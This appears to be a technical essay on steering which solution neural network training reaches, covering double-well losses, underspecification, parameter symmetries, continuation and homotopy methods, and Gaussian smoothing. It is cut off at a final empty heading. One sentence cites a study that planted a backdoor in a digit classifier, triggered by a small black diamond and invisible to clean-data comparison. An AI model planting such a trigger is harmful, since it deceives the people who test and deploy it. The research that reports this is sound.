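# Controlling Which Solution Neural Network Training Reaches

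## What it means to choose a solution

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the function fit a set of examples. For a large network, many settings of the parameters usually fit the examples equally well, but the resulting networks can give quite different outputs on new inputs. A solution is the network that a training run ends with, and researchers who try to control the solution want to influence which of these networks training reaches.

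The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples miss the desired ones. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A gradient over the whole training set is expensive, so most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random sample of the examples. The batch size is the number of examples in that sample, and a smaller batch gives a noisier estimate. Test accuracy is the share of right answers on examples that played no part in training. The seed is the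 number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data.

### A loss with two minima

A minimum is a point from which no small move lowers the loss. One parameter is enough to show how a loss can have several. Take

$$f(x) = x^4 - 2x^2 + 0.3x$$

whose graph has two valleys, hence the name double well. Its slope, $4x^3 - 4x + 0.3$, is zero at three places. Two of them are minima: $x \approx -1.036$, where the loss is about −1.31, and $x \approx 0.960$, where it is about −0.71. The third, near $x = 0.075$, is the top of the ridge between the valleys. Gradient descent with small steps only goes downhill, so a run from $x = 0$ ends in the left valley and a run from $x = 0.1$ ends in the right one. The left valley is much deeper, but the slope at $x = 0.1$ carries no information about it.

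A non-convex loss like this one can have several separate minima, so where descent ends can depend on where it starts and the path it takes. The basin of a minimum is the set of starting points from which a given training procedure ends there, so it depends on the procedure as well as the loss. For example, the slope at $x = 2$ is 24.3. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step from there goes to about 1.76, and the run settles at 0.960. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step crosses the ridge to −0.43, and the run settles at −1.036.

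### The worry about bad minima

For decades critics of neural networks worried that training could stop at a poor local minimum, with a loss far above the lowest available, and that gradient descent could not get it out. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trace this worry to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's critique of early networks. That critique centred on exclusive-or (XOR), the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In 1986 David Rumelhart and his co-authors popularised back-propagation, the standard way of computing the gradient. They replied to the critics that, in their experience, networks rarely got stuck in minima much worse than the best one.

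In *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions* (1990), Kolen and Pollack pointed out that this claim rested only on experience, and they tested how much it depended on the initial weights. They trained tiny networks on XOR. Runs rarely failed when the initial weights were within 0.5 of zero. When they widened that limit to between 2 and 4, 5 to 50 percent of runs failed to learn the function within 50,000 passes through the data. They also trained networks on OR, an easier function, and mapped which initial weights led to which final networks. They varied two of a network's nine weights and sorted the final networks by the signs of their weights. They found 37 classes, with boundaries that stayed intricate under repeated magnification. Arbitrarily close starting points could lead to different networks.

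This worry was still standard in 2007, when Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun wrote that gradient descent from random starts often appeared to get trapped in poor local minima or on plateaus (the passage is reproduced on a Simon Fraser University course page). The usual remedy was layer-wise pretraining, which trains a deep network one layer at a time before training it as a whole. Better random starts and more careful optimisers soon gave strong results without pretraining. In 2015, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in *Deep learning*, a review in *Nature*, that poor local minima were rarely a problem for large networks.

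Theory gave this optimism partial support. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that every local minimum of a certain deep-network loss is global, meaning that no other point is lower, but the proof for nonlinear networks needs an independence assumption. Without such assumptions the claim can fail. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) gives examples of datasets that create strongly suboptimal local minima. So the optimistic account describes what usually happens in large networks, but it isn't guaranteed in general. Still, if nearly every run reaches a low loss, the final loss no longer distinguishes the runs, and the question becomes which low point each one found.

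### Many networks that fit the same data

Without the term $0.3x$, the double well's two minima are at −1 and 1 and have exactly the same loss, so the loss favours neither. Large networks have a vast number of solutions with the same loss because they are overparameterised, meaning that they have enough parameters to fit the training data in many different ways.

The difficulty can arise without a ridge. Suppose a model predicts $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where $x_1$ describes the animal in a photograph and $x_2$ the background, and suppose that $x_1 = x_2 = y$ in every training example. Then every pair of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ has zero loss. These pairs form an unbroken line, and the loss is convex, so no ridge separates them. But they can give different predictions for an animal on an unfamiliar background, where $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. The weights (1, 0) predict 1, and the weights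 (0, 1) predict 0. More training examples with $x_1 = x_2 = y$ would not distinguish these two solutions, because both fit all such examples exactly.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the same comparison to a system with more unknowns than equations. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. To test for this, they varied arbitrary details such as the seed and gave the resulting networks stress tests, which are evaluations on specially designed inputs. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction, the networks performed similarly on ordinary tests but differed on the stress tests.

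They distinguish this from another failure that looks similar from outside. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the label in the training data, so the most accurate network for that data had to use them, and every well-trained run would share the defect. Steering between solutions of equal loss helps only when the wanted network is one of them, and here a network that ignored the marks would have a higher loss.

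Solutions that fit the training data equally well can differ widely in test accuracy. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With plain SGD from a random start, the network classified every training image correctly and reached 84.8 percent test accuracy. From an adversarial initialisation, made by first training the network on random labels, it again classified every training image correctly but reached 56.0 percent test accuracy.

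### Three senses of "the same solution"

Whether two runs have reached the same solution depends on what one compares: their parameters, their behaviour or their internal mechanism.

Sameness of parameters is the strictest sense, and it makes distinctions that nobody cares about. Consider a network with two hidden units, the intermediate units between input and output:

$$f(x) = a_1\,\sigma(w_1 x + b_1) + a_2\,\sigma(w_2 x + b_2)$$

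where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Exchange the three numbers of the first unit with the three numbers of the second. The parameters are now different, and the output is the same for every $x$, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the general definition: a parameter symmetry is a map $\phi$ on the parameters with $f_\theta(x) = f_{\phi(\theta)}(x)$ for all inputs and all parameters. Reordering is one. If $\sigma$ is the common ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, rescaling is another: double $w_1$ and $b_1$, halve $a_1$, and nothing changes. Kolen and Pollack's 37 classes may overstate the variety of their networks for this reason, since sorting by sign can separate two networks that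 differ only in the order of their hidden units. Large networks from different starts also lie far apart in parameters while they express similar functions (*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*, 2023), and how much of that distance reordering removes is a matter for measurement.

Two networks behave the same if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, so a claim that they do must specify which inputs. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, ran gradient descent on XOR from random starts and obtained six distinct networks with two hidden units each. All six solve the task, but they form two families that compute different functions on other inputs. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, trained a digit classifier to answer "9" whenever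 an image contained a small black diamond, a backdoor that a comparison on clean images cannot detect. Their measure compares weights, ignores the reordering of hidden units and needs no data, but it works only for networks with a modified architecture, and they doubt that an equally tractable measure exists for ordinary networks.

Mechanism is the hardest of the three to determine, because two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it by different internal steps. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives an exact example, in which a network with feedback between its units and a chain without feedback have identical input-output laws at a chosen delay. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish them. Recording from one interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

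Networks with different internal activity can still share a mechanism, however. For example, a hidden unit with an output weight of zero responds to inputs, and so alters any record of the network's internal activity, but contributes nothing to the answer. Theiss and colleagues show that spare units can make the internal representations of two networks nearly uncorrelated while both compute exactly the same function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) reports that in simpler linear networks, the same function can coexist with different representations, and similar representations can also accompany different functions. A claim about mechanism therefore has to specify which internal feature counts as the mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm for detecting a shared mechanism without first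 interpreting either network, demonstrated so far on toy and pre-trained language models.

Internal differences can matter a good deal once training resumes. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language-model-style networks on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities. The runs differed only in their seed, and their final losses fell within a 5 percent band. Yang and Park then trained each network on a new task about angles. Accuracy on combinations of cities left out of this second phase ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. They also trained two poor networks to reproduce the internal activity of a good one, and continued this training during the second phase. The poor networks' accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to imitate the good network's outputs instead left them at 0.07. The setting is small and synthetic,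 and the imitators agreed with the good network on only 83 to 84 percent of next-symbol predictions, so their behaviour was similar but not identical.

### A test of control

A test of whether an intervention controls which solution training reaches should make it hard to mistake other effects for control. One workable test is to specify the wanted solution beforehand, by its parameters, behaviour or mechanism, then train across many seeds, with and without the intervention, and compare the runs at matched training loss. The intervention gives control to the extent that it changes the share of runs that end in the specified solution.

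Matching the loss matters because otherwise a faster method will look like a more selective one. In *Untrainable elements determine what physical learning remembers* (2026), a study of learning rules for physical systems, the fastest rule appeared to generalise better than another rule after equal training time. But the other rule generalised better when the two were compared at the point where each first reached the same training loss. Matching accuracy is a weaker condition, because a network that classifies every training image correctly, as both of Liu and colleagues' classifiers did, can usually still lower its loss by making more confident predictions.

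The number of seeds needed depends on how much results vary between runs. If two of five ordinary runs reach the target and four of five treated runs do, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the treatment's favour about one time in four. Five runs were plenty for Liu and colleagues because their gap was 29 points and the spread between runs was less than one point. Similar losses across runs don't show that the runs reached the same solution. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final losses of language models with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of only about 0.008 across seeds, but Yang and Park's networks show that networks with similar losses can still differ widely. Naming the target beforehand matters because any two groups of networks will differ in something, and an experimenter who looks for a difference afterwards will find one.

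### The levers

The two-weight model of the photographs shows several ways to move the outcome along its line of zero-loss solutions.

- The start: gradient descent changes both weights by equal amounts, so a run from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5) and a run from (0.8, 0) ends at (0.9, 0.1).
- The update rule: steps four times as large for $w_1$ as for $w_2$ take the run from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.2), a small instance of Pascanu and colleagues' argument that the optimiser shapes the solution as well as the speed.
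- The penalty: a small added cost on the squares of the weights favours (0.5, 0.5) from any start.
- The data: a single photograph with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and the label 1 leaves (1, 0) as the only exact fit.

Noise does not affect this model once the loss is zero, because every example's gradient is then zero too. In a larger network, however, noise can determine whether training settles at a given minimum. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes a network trained on clothing images with full gradient descent. When training had almost converged, the experimenters switched to SGD, and the network left the minimum it was approaching and ended at a different global minimum with slightly lower test error.

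The remaining way to control the solution is to change the sequence of losses. A continuation method first solves an easy problem, then gradually changes it into the real one, starting each step from the previous answer. In the double well, adding the term $-2x$ to the loss removes the left valley, so every small-step run ends at the one remaining minimum, near $x = 1.17$. As the added term is gradually reduced to zero, the minimum moves to 0.960 and the run follows it. With starts spread evenly between −1 and 1, plain descent ends in the right valley about 46 percent of the time, while this procedure ends there every time, even though the left valley is deeper.

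## Theorems on following a minimum while the loss changes

The tilt worked in the double well because the minimum moved continuously and never vanished. With other losses the minimum may vanish, and continuation theorems give conditions under which it continues to exist.

A homotopy is a continuous family of problems that joins an easy problem to the target. For losses, the simplest one mixes the two:

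$$F(\theta, t) = (1-t)\,M(\theta) + t\,L(\theta)$$

where $M$ is the easy loss, $L$ is the target loss and $t$ goes from 0 to 1. In the double well, $M$ was the target loss with $-2x$ added. Averaging the loss over random perturbations, then shrinking them, gives another homotopy, though not one of this linear form.

### The path of stationary points

A stationary point of $F$ at a given $t$ is a point where the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is zero. Minima, maxima and saddle points are all stationary. At a saddle point, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A continuation method is designed to follow a curve $\theta(t)$ of stationary points.

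Whether there is a curve to follow depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $F$ with respect to $\theta$. Suppose the gradient of $F$ is continuously differentiable, $\theta_0$ is stationary at $t_0$, and the Hessian there is nonsingular, meaning that $Hv = 0$ only for $v = 0$. Then, by the implicit function theorem, there is exactly one stationary point near $\theta_0$ for every $t$ close enough to $t_0$, and it moves smoothly as $t$ changes.

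Its velocity follows from differentiating the condition $\nabla_\theta F(\theta(t), t) = 0$ with respect to $t$:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} + \frac{\partial}{\partial t}\nabla_\theta F = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = -H^{-1}\bigl(\nabla L(\theta) - \nabla M(\theta)\bigr)$$

The inverse of the Hessian makes the point move fast in directions where the curvature is low.

The theorem is local, so following a minimum from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ requires that the Hessian stay nonsingular along the whole path and that the path stay bounded. Then the stationary point remains a minimum, because an eigenvalue of the Hessian cannot become negative without first passing through zero. Every run that starts at the same minimum and follows the path closely therefore ends at the same minimum.

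Those conditions are hard to establish for a neural network. Pathak and Paffenroth (2025), in *Principled Curriculum Learning using Parameter Continuation Methods*, justify continuation for networks by the implicit function theorem, but say they know of no result on the global structure of the path. Chen and Hao (2019), in *A homotopy training algorithm for fully connected neural networks*, grow a small network into a larger one, and their proof that the path exists assumes a convex loss. Their result also concerns the final value of the loss, so it doesn't determine which minimum a run reaches when several share that value, as in the two-weight model of the photographs.

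### Predictor and corrector steps

A second double well has simpler numbers:

$$f_c(x) = \tfrac{1}{4}x^4 - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + cx$$

Here the tilt $c$ serves as $t$. Stationary points satisfy $x^3 - x + c = 0$, and their velocity is $dx/dc = -1/(3x^2 - 1)$. At $c = -0.5$ the only stationary point is a minimum at $x \approx 1.1915$.

A predictor-corrector method follows the curve in steps. The predictor extrapolates along the velocity, and the corrector then solves the stationarity equation at the new $c$, starting from the predicted point. For a step from $c = -0.5$ to $c = -0.3$, the velocity is about −0.307, so the prediction is 1.1301. One Newton iteration, which subtracts the remaining slope divided by the curvature, gives 1.1254, correct to four decimal places.

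The Hessian is impractical to compute for a network with millions of parameters. Pathak and Paffenroth describe a version that requires less computation, natural parameter continuation, in which the predictor only raises $t$ and the corrector is ordinary gradient-based training from the old parameters. The step in $t$ must be small enough that the old parameters lie in the basin of the moved minimum.

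One can build a tilt like this for any loss and any starting point. *Continuation methods for higher-order topology optimization* (2026) describes a "global homotopy" for solving equations $G(x) = 0$. It replaces them with $G(x) - (1-t)G(x_0) = 0$, so that the starting point $x_0$ is a solution at $t = 0$. If $G$ is the gradient of a loss, this adds a linear term to the loss that makes $x_0$ stationary at $t = 0$, but $x_0$ may be a maximum or a saddle point.

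### Where the minimum vanishes

A run that follows the minimum from $c = -0.5$ to $c = 0$ ends at $x = 1$. A run that starts at $c = 0.5$, where the only minimum is at $x = -1.1915$, and follows it down to $c = 0$ ends at $x = -1$. These two minima have exactly the same loss, so the direction of the tilt alone determines which one the run reaches. This is control in the sense of the first section, although someone has to know beforehand which tilt leads to which minimum.

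If the first run continues from $c = 0$ to $c = 0.3$, the path stays smooth and the run arrives at $x \approx 0.79$, where the loss is 0.02. The other minimum, near −1.13, has a loss of −0.57. The left well became deeper as soon as $c$ passed zero, but nothing changed abruptly near the point the run was following. A smooth path therefore does not guarantee that the end point is the best minimum.

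The minimum moves faster as $c$ increases beyond 0.3, with its velocity going from −1.2 at $c = 0.3$ to −5.3 at $c = 0.38$. At $c \approx 0.385$ and $x \approx 0.577$, the curvature $3x^2 - 1$ reaches zero, and the minimum and the top of the ridge merge and vanish at a point called a fold. Past the fold, the slope is positive all the way to the left well, so descent carries the run to $x \approx -1.155$.

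The jump is irreversible. If $c$ returns to 0.3, the run stays in the left well and ends near −1.13. A schedule that goes straight to 0.3 and one that goes to 0.4 and back therefore end at different minima, even though they have the same start and the same final loss function. Here the schedule that overshoots happens to reach the better minimum, but in general a jump goes wherever descent from the fold leads, and the implicit function theorem no longer applies.

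*Global Optimality in Bivariate Gradient-based DAG Learning* (Deng, Bello and colleagues, 2023) proves that the schedule for changing a loss can determine which minimum is reached in a problem from statistics, learning which of two variables influences the other. The parameters $x$ and $y$ are the strengths of influence in the two directions, and at most one may be nonzero. The loss is $\mu f(x,y) + x^2y^2/2$, where $f$ measures the fit and the second term penalises influence in both directions. When $\mu$ is large there is a single stationary point. Below a threshold there are three: the global minimum, a saddle point and a spurious minimum with a wide basin. The paper derives a schedule for lowering $\mu$ that leads from every starting point to the correct answer in the limit, because the solution at each value of $\mu$ lies in the global minimum's basin for the next value. It also shows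 that another schedule ends in the spurious minimum.

This guarantee of a global minimum depends on a complete description of every stationary point and its basin. Deng and colleagues point out that one could solve the two-variable problem by trying both directions, and they leave problems with more variables to future work.

### Getting past a fold

At a fold, the path continues but turns back in $c$, so $c$ can no longer serve as its coordinate. Pseudo-arclength continuation instead uses the distance $s$ along the path and treats both $x$ and $c$ as unknowns. The predictor moves a distance $\Delta s$ along the tangent. The corrector then solves for a stationary point on the line (in higher dimensions, the hyperplane) that passes through the predicted point perpendicular to the tangent.

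From $x = 0.630$, $c = 0.380$, just before the fold, a predictor step of 0.1 goes to $x \approx 0.532$, $c \approx 0.399$, where there is no stationary point. The corrector then changes both $x$ and $c$ and arrives at $x \approx 0.528$, $c \approx 0.381$. The method has passed the fold, but the curvature at the new point is −0.16, so the point is now the top of the ridge rather than a minimum.

If the method continues, $c$ falls and the curve crosses $c = 0.3$ a second time at $x \approx 0.34$, still on the ridge. It turns again at a second fold, at $c \approx -0.385$ and $x \approx -0.577$, then follows a minimum and crosses $c = 0.3$ for the third time near $x = -1.13$. So arclength continuation reaches the better minimum only by passing along a ridge of maxima. Plain gradient descent cannot be the corrector on the ridge, because it moves away from maxima. Pathak and Paffenroth, who adapt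 the method to train small networks, describe arclength as a way to parametrise all the families of minima. In this example, that description is accurate only if one adds that a branch of maxima joins the families.

Minima ordinarily disappear at a fold. A fold is one kind of bifurcation, which is a change in the number or type of stationary points at some value of $t$. Another kind, the pitchfork, is common in symmetric losses. The loss $x^4/4 - \mu x^2/2$ has a single minimum at zero while $\mu$ is negative. When $\mu$ becomes positive, zero becomes a maximum and two minima appear at $\pm\sqrt{\mu}$. Neither minimum is favored because the loss is symmetric, so a tiny asymmetry can determine which one a run reaches. With $0.001x$ added to the loss, a run that follows the minimum from $\mu = -1$ to $\mu = 1$ ends at about −1.0005, and with $-0.001x$ it ends at about 1.0005. A weak push near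 the pitchfork has as much effect on the final minimum as a strong push later, but noise near the pitchfork can override the weak push.

Stationary points of a neural network's loss can bifurcate as its activation function changes gradually. Alexander (2026), in *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold*, studies a homotopy from a linear network to a nonlinear one, in which each hidden unit outputs $(1-\lambda)z + \lambda\sigma(z)$ as $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1. The paper derives conditions under which a path of stationary points splits in a pitchfork bifurcation. *Nonlinear Dynamics In Optimization Landscape of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) considers two-layer networks trained to imitate a fixed network. Their units multiply negative inputs by a small slope, and new branches of stationary points emerge from the global minima as this slope changes.

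### Flat sets of solutions

For large networks the difficulty begins before any fold, because the Hessian is usually singular at the start. The loss in the two-weight model is proportional to $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$. Its Hessian is proportional to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which sends the direction $(1, -1)$ to zero. That is the direction of the line of zero-loss solutions. The same happens on any smooth curve of minima: the gradient is zero all along the curve, so its derivative along the curve, which is the Hessian times the tangent, is zero too.

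Alexander counts the flat directions for a linear network with $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden units whose output weights stay fixed. Only one combination of the hidden weights for each input affects the output, which leaves $(m-1)d$ flat directions. With 10 inputs and 100 hidden units, 990 of the 1,000 directions are flat. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the Hessian of a modern overparameterised network as almost always rank deficient, or singular. Its theorem assumes that the only flat directions are those along the set of minima. Under that assumption, the loss determines the position across the set but not along it.

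Suppose a run is at $(0.9, 0.1)$ on the zero-loss line when the loss gains a small penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. The penalty's gradient has a component along $(1, -1)$, but the Hessian times any velocity has none. The velocity equation therefore has no solution, and no smooth path of minima starts at this point. The penalised loss has its single minimum at $w_1 = w_2 = 1/(2+\alpha)$, which does not approach $(0.9, 0.1)$ as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero.

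In this model, the penalty raises the zero curvature to $\alpha$. This makes the Hessian nonsingular, as the theorem requires, so a unique path exists from then on. Alexander proves the same for his linear network with fixed output weights, at least for the first part of the path. However, the penalty has already selected the solution before continuation starts. It also shifts the fit slightly, so that with $\alpha = 0.01$ the weights add up to 0.995 instead of 1.

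Centring the penalty on a different point lets us choose which solution training favours. A penalty on the squared distance from a point $a$ favours the zero-loss solution nearest to $a$, so $a = (1, 0)$ gives nearly $(1, 0)$, the network that uses only the animal. In a large network, choosing $a$ requires some knowledge of where the wanted solution lies. The pull along a flat direction is also weak. With a learning rate of 0.1, $\alpha = 0.01$ and a loss of half the squared error, the difference between the two weights takes about 700 steps to halve.

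### Regularised two-layer networks

The repair is incomplete when both layers are free to change. In *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2025) determine the exact shape of the set of optimal parameters for two-layer ReLU networks with a quadratic penalty on all weights. They rewrite training as an equivalent convex problem, describe all of its solutions, and translate them back into network parameters. The shape depends on the number of hidden units $m$, the number of examples $n$, and two critical widths. The smaller width, $m^*$, is the fewest units an optimal solution can have. The larger, $M^*$, is the most it can have while its units remain linearly independent.

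| Hidden units | Set of optimal parameters |
|---|---|
| $m = m^*$ | finitely many separate points |
| $m \ge m^* + 1$ | contains a continuum |
| $m = M^*$ | not connected, with at least one isolated point |
| $m \ge M^* + 1$ | no isolated points, and every solution connects to its own reorderings |
| $m \ge \min(m^* + M^*,\ n + 1)$ | a single connected set |

The continuum of optima comes from splitting a hidden unit in two. A unit with input weights $w$ and output weight $a$ can be replaced by one with weights $\sqrt{p}\,w$ and $\sqrt{p}\,a$ and another with weights $\sqrt{1-p}\,w$ and $\sqrt{1-p}\,a$. For every $p$ between 0 and 1, the outputs of the two units add up to the old output and their squared weights add up to the old total, so neither the fit nor the penalty changes. Every unpenalised network of this kind also has infinitely many optima because its ReLU units can be rescaled,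 but the penalty removes that freedom.

Splitting changes the parameters but not the function. In an example from the same paper, the optima also differ as functions. The data are two points, $(-\sqrt{3}, 1)$ and $(\sqrt{3}, 1)$, and the penalty strength is 0.1. With one hidden unit, the optimal function is constant at 0.95. With two units, a second optimum appears in which each unit fits one data point. It has the same penalised loss and also equals 0.95 at both data points, but it equals 0.475 at $x = 0$. With three units, a continuous set of optima joins the two functions. A path that reaches this set can end at a function with any value between 0.475 and 0.95 at $x = 0$, and the implicit function theorem does not determine which.

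Kim and colleagues conjecture that such data are exceptional and that the optimum is unique up to reordering for almost every dataset, but they leave the proof to future work. If a version of this is true for the functions, a quadratic penalty of this kind would normally leave one optimal function. Continuation could still help to reach it, but the penalty would determine which of the functions that fit the data is optimal.

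### Guarantees for almost every start

Other work drops the requirement that the path follow a minimum and requires only that it reach $t = 1$. In general, a path of stationary points can turn back and return to $t = 0$, split into branches, or go off to infinity. In *Finding zeroes of maps* (1978), Shui-Nee Chow, John Mallet-Paret and James Yorke introduced homotopies that avoid these failures for almost all choices of a starting parameter. They are called "probability-one homotopies" for this reason. *A New Probability-one Homotopy Method for Solving Minimum-Time Low-Thrust Orbital Transfer Problems* (2018) explains that the method can fail only for starting points in a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen start works with probability one.

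The random start prevents branching, but the path can still have folds, so it must be parameterized by arclength. Showing that the path stays bounded requires a separate argument. *Theory of Globally Convergent Probability-One Homotopies for Nonlinear Programming* reports that these methods succeeded on many engineering problems where other algorithms failed, although the maps used in practice mostly lacked a convergence theory. A path that avoids every branch point can still pass close to one. In *Branch points of homotopies, Part I*, Hauenstein, Hills and colleagues treat this as a concern for finite-precision calculations.

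Coetzee and Stonick, in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, brought the approach to neural networks in 1996. They solve

$$(1-t)(\theta - \theta_0) + t\,\nabla\bigl(L(\theta) + \mu\,\psi(\|\theta - a\|^2)\bigr) = 0$$

where $\theta_0$ is the start, $L$ is the mean squared error, and the term with $\mu$ is a penalty on distance from $a$. At $t = 0$ the only solution is $\theta_0$. They prove that for almost every choice of $\theta_0$ and $a$, the path from $\theta_0$ stays bounded and reaches at least one stationary point of the penalised loss.

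The theorem does not establish how good that point is. If the first point reached at $t = 1$ has no flat directions, it must have an even number of downhill directions, because the direction of travel in $t$ reverses each time the determinant of the Hessian changes sign. With one parameter, the point must therefore be a minimum, but with more parameters it can also be a saddle point with two downhill directions.

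Coetzee and Stonick then used the method to list the stationary points for XOR on a network with two hidden units. They ran four algorithms from the same 250 random starts. Conjugate gradient, a descent method that finds only minima, found 17. Their full procedure, which adds a second homotopy to move between disconnected paths, found the same 17 minima and 44 saddle points. Swapping the two hidden units or flipping their signs gives up to eight equivalent networks for each of these 61 points, for a total of 488 solutions, 136 of them minima. Only 4 of the 17 minima classify all four inputs correctly, while the other 13 classify two correctly.

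So a guarantee of reaching a stationary point is weak even for a network this small. The full procedure found almost every solution from every start, so the choice of start had little effect on the result. An experimenter could choose from the finished list, but the list grows quickly. On a second problem with 45 data points and five hidden units, the procedure was still finding new solutions after several weeks, and the count, including all equivalent copies, had passed 6.6 million. The theorem implies that every solution can be reached from some start, but the proof of this uses the solution itself as the start.

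### The hardness of training

A result from complexity theory makes it unlikely that a better homotopy could lead to the best minimum every time. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network of three units, two hidden and one output, is NP-complete. Each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and the problem is to decide whether any weights classify a given set of examples correctly. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can do this for every dataset in a time that grows only polynomially with the dataset's size. For some datasets, then, any continuation method, whatever its easy problem and schedule, must take more than polynomial time or end at a network that makes errors when a perfect one exists.

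Blum and Rivest's hardness result concerns the worst case and a network of fixed, minimal size. Particular families of problems can still be easy, such as Deng and colleagues' two-variable case, even though the general problem of learning such structures is also NP-complete. Extra units can also make fitting much easier. In Kim and colleagues' setting, once there are more hidden units than examples, a path along which the penalised loss never rises leads from any parameters to any global minimum, though descent may not follow it. Blum and Rivest's proof also doesn't cover the choice between networks that already fit the data. Their problem accepts any perfect classifier, so its hardness is no reason to think that steering a large network from one perfect fit to another is hard. The proof doesn't provide a method for doing so either.

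## Theorems on smoothing the loss

Tilting the double well led every run to the same minimum, but it required knowing which way to tilt. Smoothing does not require this knowledge because it builds the easy problem from the target loss, replacing the loss at each point with its average over random perturbations of that point. Graduated optimisation is a form of continuation that starts from a heavily smoothed loss and reduces the smoothing in stages. Andrew Blake and Andrew Zisserman first formulated it explicitly in 1987, for problems in computer vision.

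### The smoothed loss and its gradient

Gaussian smoothing with width $s$ replaces a loss $f$ by

$$f_s(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\bigl[f(\theta + s z)\bigr]$$

where $z$ holds one independent standard normal number for each parameter. Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, use uniform-ball smoothing instead:

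$$\hat f_\delta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\bigl[f(\theta + \delta u)\bigr]$$

where $u$ is a random point of the ball of radius 1. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, $\hat f_\delta$ differs from $f$ by at most $\delta L$ at every point, so the error disappears as $\delta$ shrinks.

Computing either average exactly means integrating over every parameter, which is impractical for a network. The gradient is much easier to estimate. For a well-behaved loss, the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives:

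$$\nabla f_s(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\nabla f(\theta + s z)\bigr]$$

So one can draw a single perturbation, compute the ordinary gradient at the perturbed parameters, and use it to update the unperturbed parameters. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is the smoothed gradient, and it takes about as much compute as an ordinary gradient.

The double well $f(x) = x^4 - 2x^2 + 0.3x$ has slope −0.096 at $x = 0.1$, so plain descent from there goes right, into the shallower well. With $s = 0.577$, the draws $z = 1$ and $z = -1$ give slopes of −1.17 and 1.77. Their average is 0.304, which for this function equals the smoothed slope exactly, so descent on the smoothed loss goes left.

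### The double well under smoothing

The average of $(x + sz)^4$ is $x^4 + 6s^2x^2 + 3s^4$, and the average of $(x+sz)^2$ is $x^2 + s^2$. The smoothed double well is therefore

$$f_s(x) = x^4 + (6s^2 - 2)\,x^2 + 0.3x + \text{constant}$$

The function has two wells because its quadratic coefficient is negative, and smoothing raises that coefficient. Once $s^2$ is at least 1/3, the coefficient is no longer negative and the smoothed function is convex.

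| Width $s$ | Left minimum | Right minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | none |
| 0.577 | −0.42 | none |
| 0.5 | −0.61 | none |
| 0.3 | −0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0 | −1.036 | 0.960 |

A run that begins with $s = 0.577$ first goes to −0.42, wherever it starts. As $s$ shrinks, the minimum moves left continuously and the run follows it. When the right well reappears at a fold near $s = 0.47$, the run is already near −0.67, so it stays on the left and ends in the deeper well.

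Smoothing found a lower loss here, but it can fail to choose between solutions of equal loss. Without the term $0.3x$, the smoothed function is symmetric at every width. Its minimum stays at zero until $s^2$ falls to 1/3, then splits into two equal minima, and even tiny noise decides which one the run reaches. In the two-weight model of the photographs, with a loss of half the squared error, smoothing only adds the constant $s^2$ to the loss. The line of zero-loss solutions stays flat, so the starting weights still determine where on it a run ends.

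### A deep narrow well and a shallow wide one

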